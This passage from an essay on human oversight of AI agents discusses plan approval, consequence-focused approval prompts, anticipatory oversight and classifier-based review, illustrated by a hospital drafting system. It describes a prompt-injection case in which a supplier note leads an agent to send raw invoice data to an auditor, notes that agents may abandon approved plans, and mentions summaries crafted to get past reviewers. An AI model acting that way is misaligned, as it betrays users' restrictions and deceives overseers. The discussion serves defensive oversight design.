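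The hospital's newer agent might produce a plan that classifies the child's message as a mild stomach illness and proposes advice on home care. A doctor could object to that classification more easily than notice a sentence missing from a long, courteous reply. The classification could still anchor the doctor's judgment, so it should appear only after the doctor has judged the urgency.

After showing a person its plan, an agent can still pause for confirmation before it finishes the task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation partway through a task with confirmation only at the end. Its 48 participants finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks, and 81% preferred them. Catching a mistake early presumably leaves less work to redo. These results concern time and preference, so they don't show that people would catch dangerous actions more often.

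The main weakness of plan approval is that an agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. If something the agent reads partway through the task changes its behaviour, the approval offers little protection.

### Showing consequences

In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw data.

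Their alternative prompt repeats the user's restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It also links this statement to the recorded steps that support it. They compared it with three other prompts, using 80 unpaid volunteers who each judged six harmful and six harmless requests:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
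|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full history in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

This is the most encouraging trial of these remedies, because the catch rate rose much more than the share of harmless requests refused. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points could be due to chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). The analysis wasn't preregistered. Participants found the two most detailed prompts much more demanding than the short one.

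The tradeoff changes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the percentages in the table stay the same. Replacing the short description with the consequence prompt would stop about 3 more harmful actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and take nearly five more hours. That is worthwhile if the 3 actions would have deleted a company's records, but not if they were routine edits. So consequence prompts work best when people are also asked to approve fewer actions.

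Somebody also has to supply the statement of consequences. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 test violations. A monitor can do this from a record of what the agent did, but the hospital's prompt would have to include a warning such as "The patient reports an urgent symptom, and this reply doesn't tell them to seek care". Writing that warning requires the medical judgement that the drafting system failed to show. An attacker might also exploit people's trust in summaries. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to get past human reviewers.

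### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the person's work to before and after the agent acts. They call this anticipatory oversight. Beforehand, the person who deploys the agent writes what they call a normative agenda, with four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which takes priority when they conflict;
- the limits on what it may do, and which data and tools it may use;
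- the values and commitments it should weigh when no specific rule settles a case;
- the conditions under which it must stop and ask a person.

The agent then works within these terms. Afterwards, the person inspects the records and revises the agenda before the cycle starts again.

In their example, a research-group leader has an AI secretary that declines some meetings each day, with a good reason for each refusal. Over a week, it mostly turns away students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares about supervising students but never thought to write that down. She could approve every refusal without noticing the pattern, but inspecting the whole week would reveal it.

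The drafting system repeatedly leaves out urgent advice, which is the same kind of pattern. Under anticipatory oversight, the hospital might let the system answer questions about appointments, require it to pass any message about a symptom to a nurse, and every week compare a sample of replies with the patients' messages.

Baum and colleagues also use the cycle to identify who should answer for a failure. The person is at fault if they left something important out of the agenda or never inspected the records. The provider has to answer if the agenda was reasonable but the software couldn't represent it or the agent didn't follow it.

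Yan's experiment tested the first step, and the results were discouraging. Most participants didn't set limits even when the software offered them only four simple choices. A hospital that writes "ask the doctor" for every kind of message likewise has an agenda that leaves everything to approval. But Yan's participants couldn't revise their rules after seeing what the assistant did, and such revision is a central part of Baum and colleagues' proposal.

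A more general objection is that anticipatory oversight can become a ritual too. A hospital could keep a long agenda and sign an inspection form every week without ever changing the system. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre". They don't claim to solve it, but reply that their requirements make the pretence easier to recognise. The agenda must give reasons, not just list rules, and someone must check the records for patterns. The overseer also remains answerable for harm even if the paperwork is in order.

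This reply is right but incomplete, because someone has to check the inspections to recognise that they have become a ritual. The hospital could test its inspectors as it tests its doctors, by planting a pattern of omissions in copies of the records and seeing whether the inspectors find it. It could also change one limit in a test version of the system and check whether the system's behaviour changes. If a year of inspections has led to no revisions, either the first agenda was unusually good or nobody is inspecting properly.

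Inspection also takes time that the person may not have, as Baum and colleagues admit. Their theory covers a single person who deploys an agent, and they say applying it to an institution needs further work. A hospital, for example, would have to decide which employee writes the agenda and which can suspend the system.

The need for anticipatory oversight depends on how long an agent works alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ordinary approval may still be practical for many of these. Limits set in advance also can't replace the doctor's judgement about a patient whose message nobody foresaw, so the agenda needs conditions for bringing a person back in.

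### When a classifier replaces the approver

If a classifier catches more faults than people do, removing the human approver may be the safest change. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than its paid testers refused, though the comparison left out how many harmless commands the classifier and the testers rejected. Hossain and colleagues also used their monitor to block actions automatically. This reduced the share of tests in which one agent carried out a harmful action from 43.3% to 5.0%.

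Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a model can't fully replace the person because the user's instructions rarely contain everything the user wants, and an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the model that checks it. As further evidence, they report that as of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked people for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That evidence has become weaker since Anthropic made its classifier the default for most subscribers in August.

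Their point about missing information is stronger. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven overreach actions for the user, so blocking every flagged action would have stopped them all, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. Only the user could say whether an action was welcome. Whether a symptom is urgent doesn't depend on the doctor's wishes, so the argument gives less reason to keep a doctor whose only task is to spot urgent symptoms.

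When a classifier releases a reply, no person has approved it, so the hospital shouldn't put the doctor's name under it. The hospital is responsible for relying on the classifier, including for the errors it had reason to expect. If the classifier stops 89% of faulty drafts in the hospital's tests, the hospital has accepted in advance that the other 11% will reach patients, although it doesn't know which patients. It may be able to justify this if its doctors would have let two-thirds of the faulty drafts through. It would still owe an injured patient that explanation, and the company would have to answer for any misleading claims about the classifier's accuracy.

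An individual who switches on a coding agent's automatic mode is in a similar position to the hospital, but usually knows much less about the error rates. If the mode was on by default, the provider made most of that choice. The user is still responsible for the task they set and the access they gave the agent.

Many workflows will mix the two, with the classifier releasing some actions and passing others to a person. The approver is then responsible only for decisions about the actions they see. Someone else has to check what the classifier released, or nobody will discover the faults it regularly misses.

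### Duties in the hospital

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between overseeing individual outputs, overseeing how the system performs over time, and checking whether the organisation meets its legal and contractual obligations. The doctor can do only the first, because the other two require access to many drafts and the authority to change the system or the schedule.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's oversight rules into questions for organisations that use AI in hiring. Two examples are whether more than one person oversees each case and whether reviewers' disagreements with the AI lead to changes in the system. These are good questions, but an organisation could answer yes to both and still miss most errors, so the table calls for evidence of results where the hospital or company can obtain it.

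| Who | Duty | Evidence that would show it was met |
|---|---|---|
| The company (provider) | Test whether drafts leave out urgent advice, repeat the tests after every update, and tell the hospital the results. | Results for pairs of messages that differ only in an urgent symptom, and dated reports to the hospital |
| The company (provider) | Show the patient's message and record next to the draft, and make editing as easy as approving. | Trials in which doctors using the screen catch more faults without refusing many more sound drafts |
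| The hospital (deployer) | Decide which messages the system may answer and which must go straight to a person. | Written limits, and revisions that followed inspections |
| The hospital (deployer) | Give doctors enough time, and make sure that somebody acts on refused drafts. | Time spent per draft compared with the time a careful check takes, and records of how soon patients with refused drafts got a reply |
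| The hospital (deployer) | Measure the catch rate and correct the causes of missed faults. | Results from planted errors and second reviews, with the changes that followed |
| The doctor (approver) | Read the patient's message and judge its urgency before sending a reply. | An urgency rating recorded before the draft appeared |
| The doctor (approver) | Correct or refuse faulty drafts that a competent doctor could recognise in the time available. | Edits and refusals, compared with what other doctors caught under the same conditions |
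| The doctor (approver) | Report conditions that make checking impossible, and stop approving drafts unread. | Dated reports to the hospital, and drafts returned as unreviewed |
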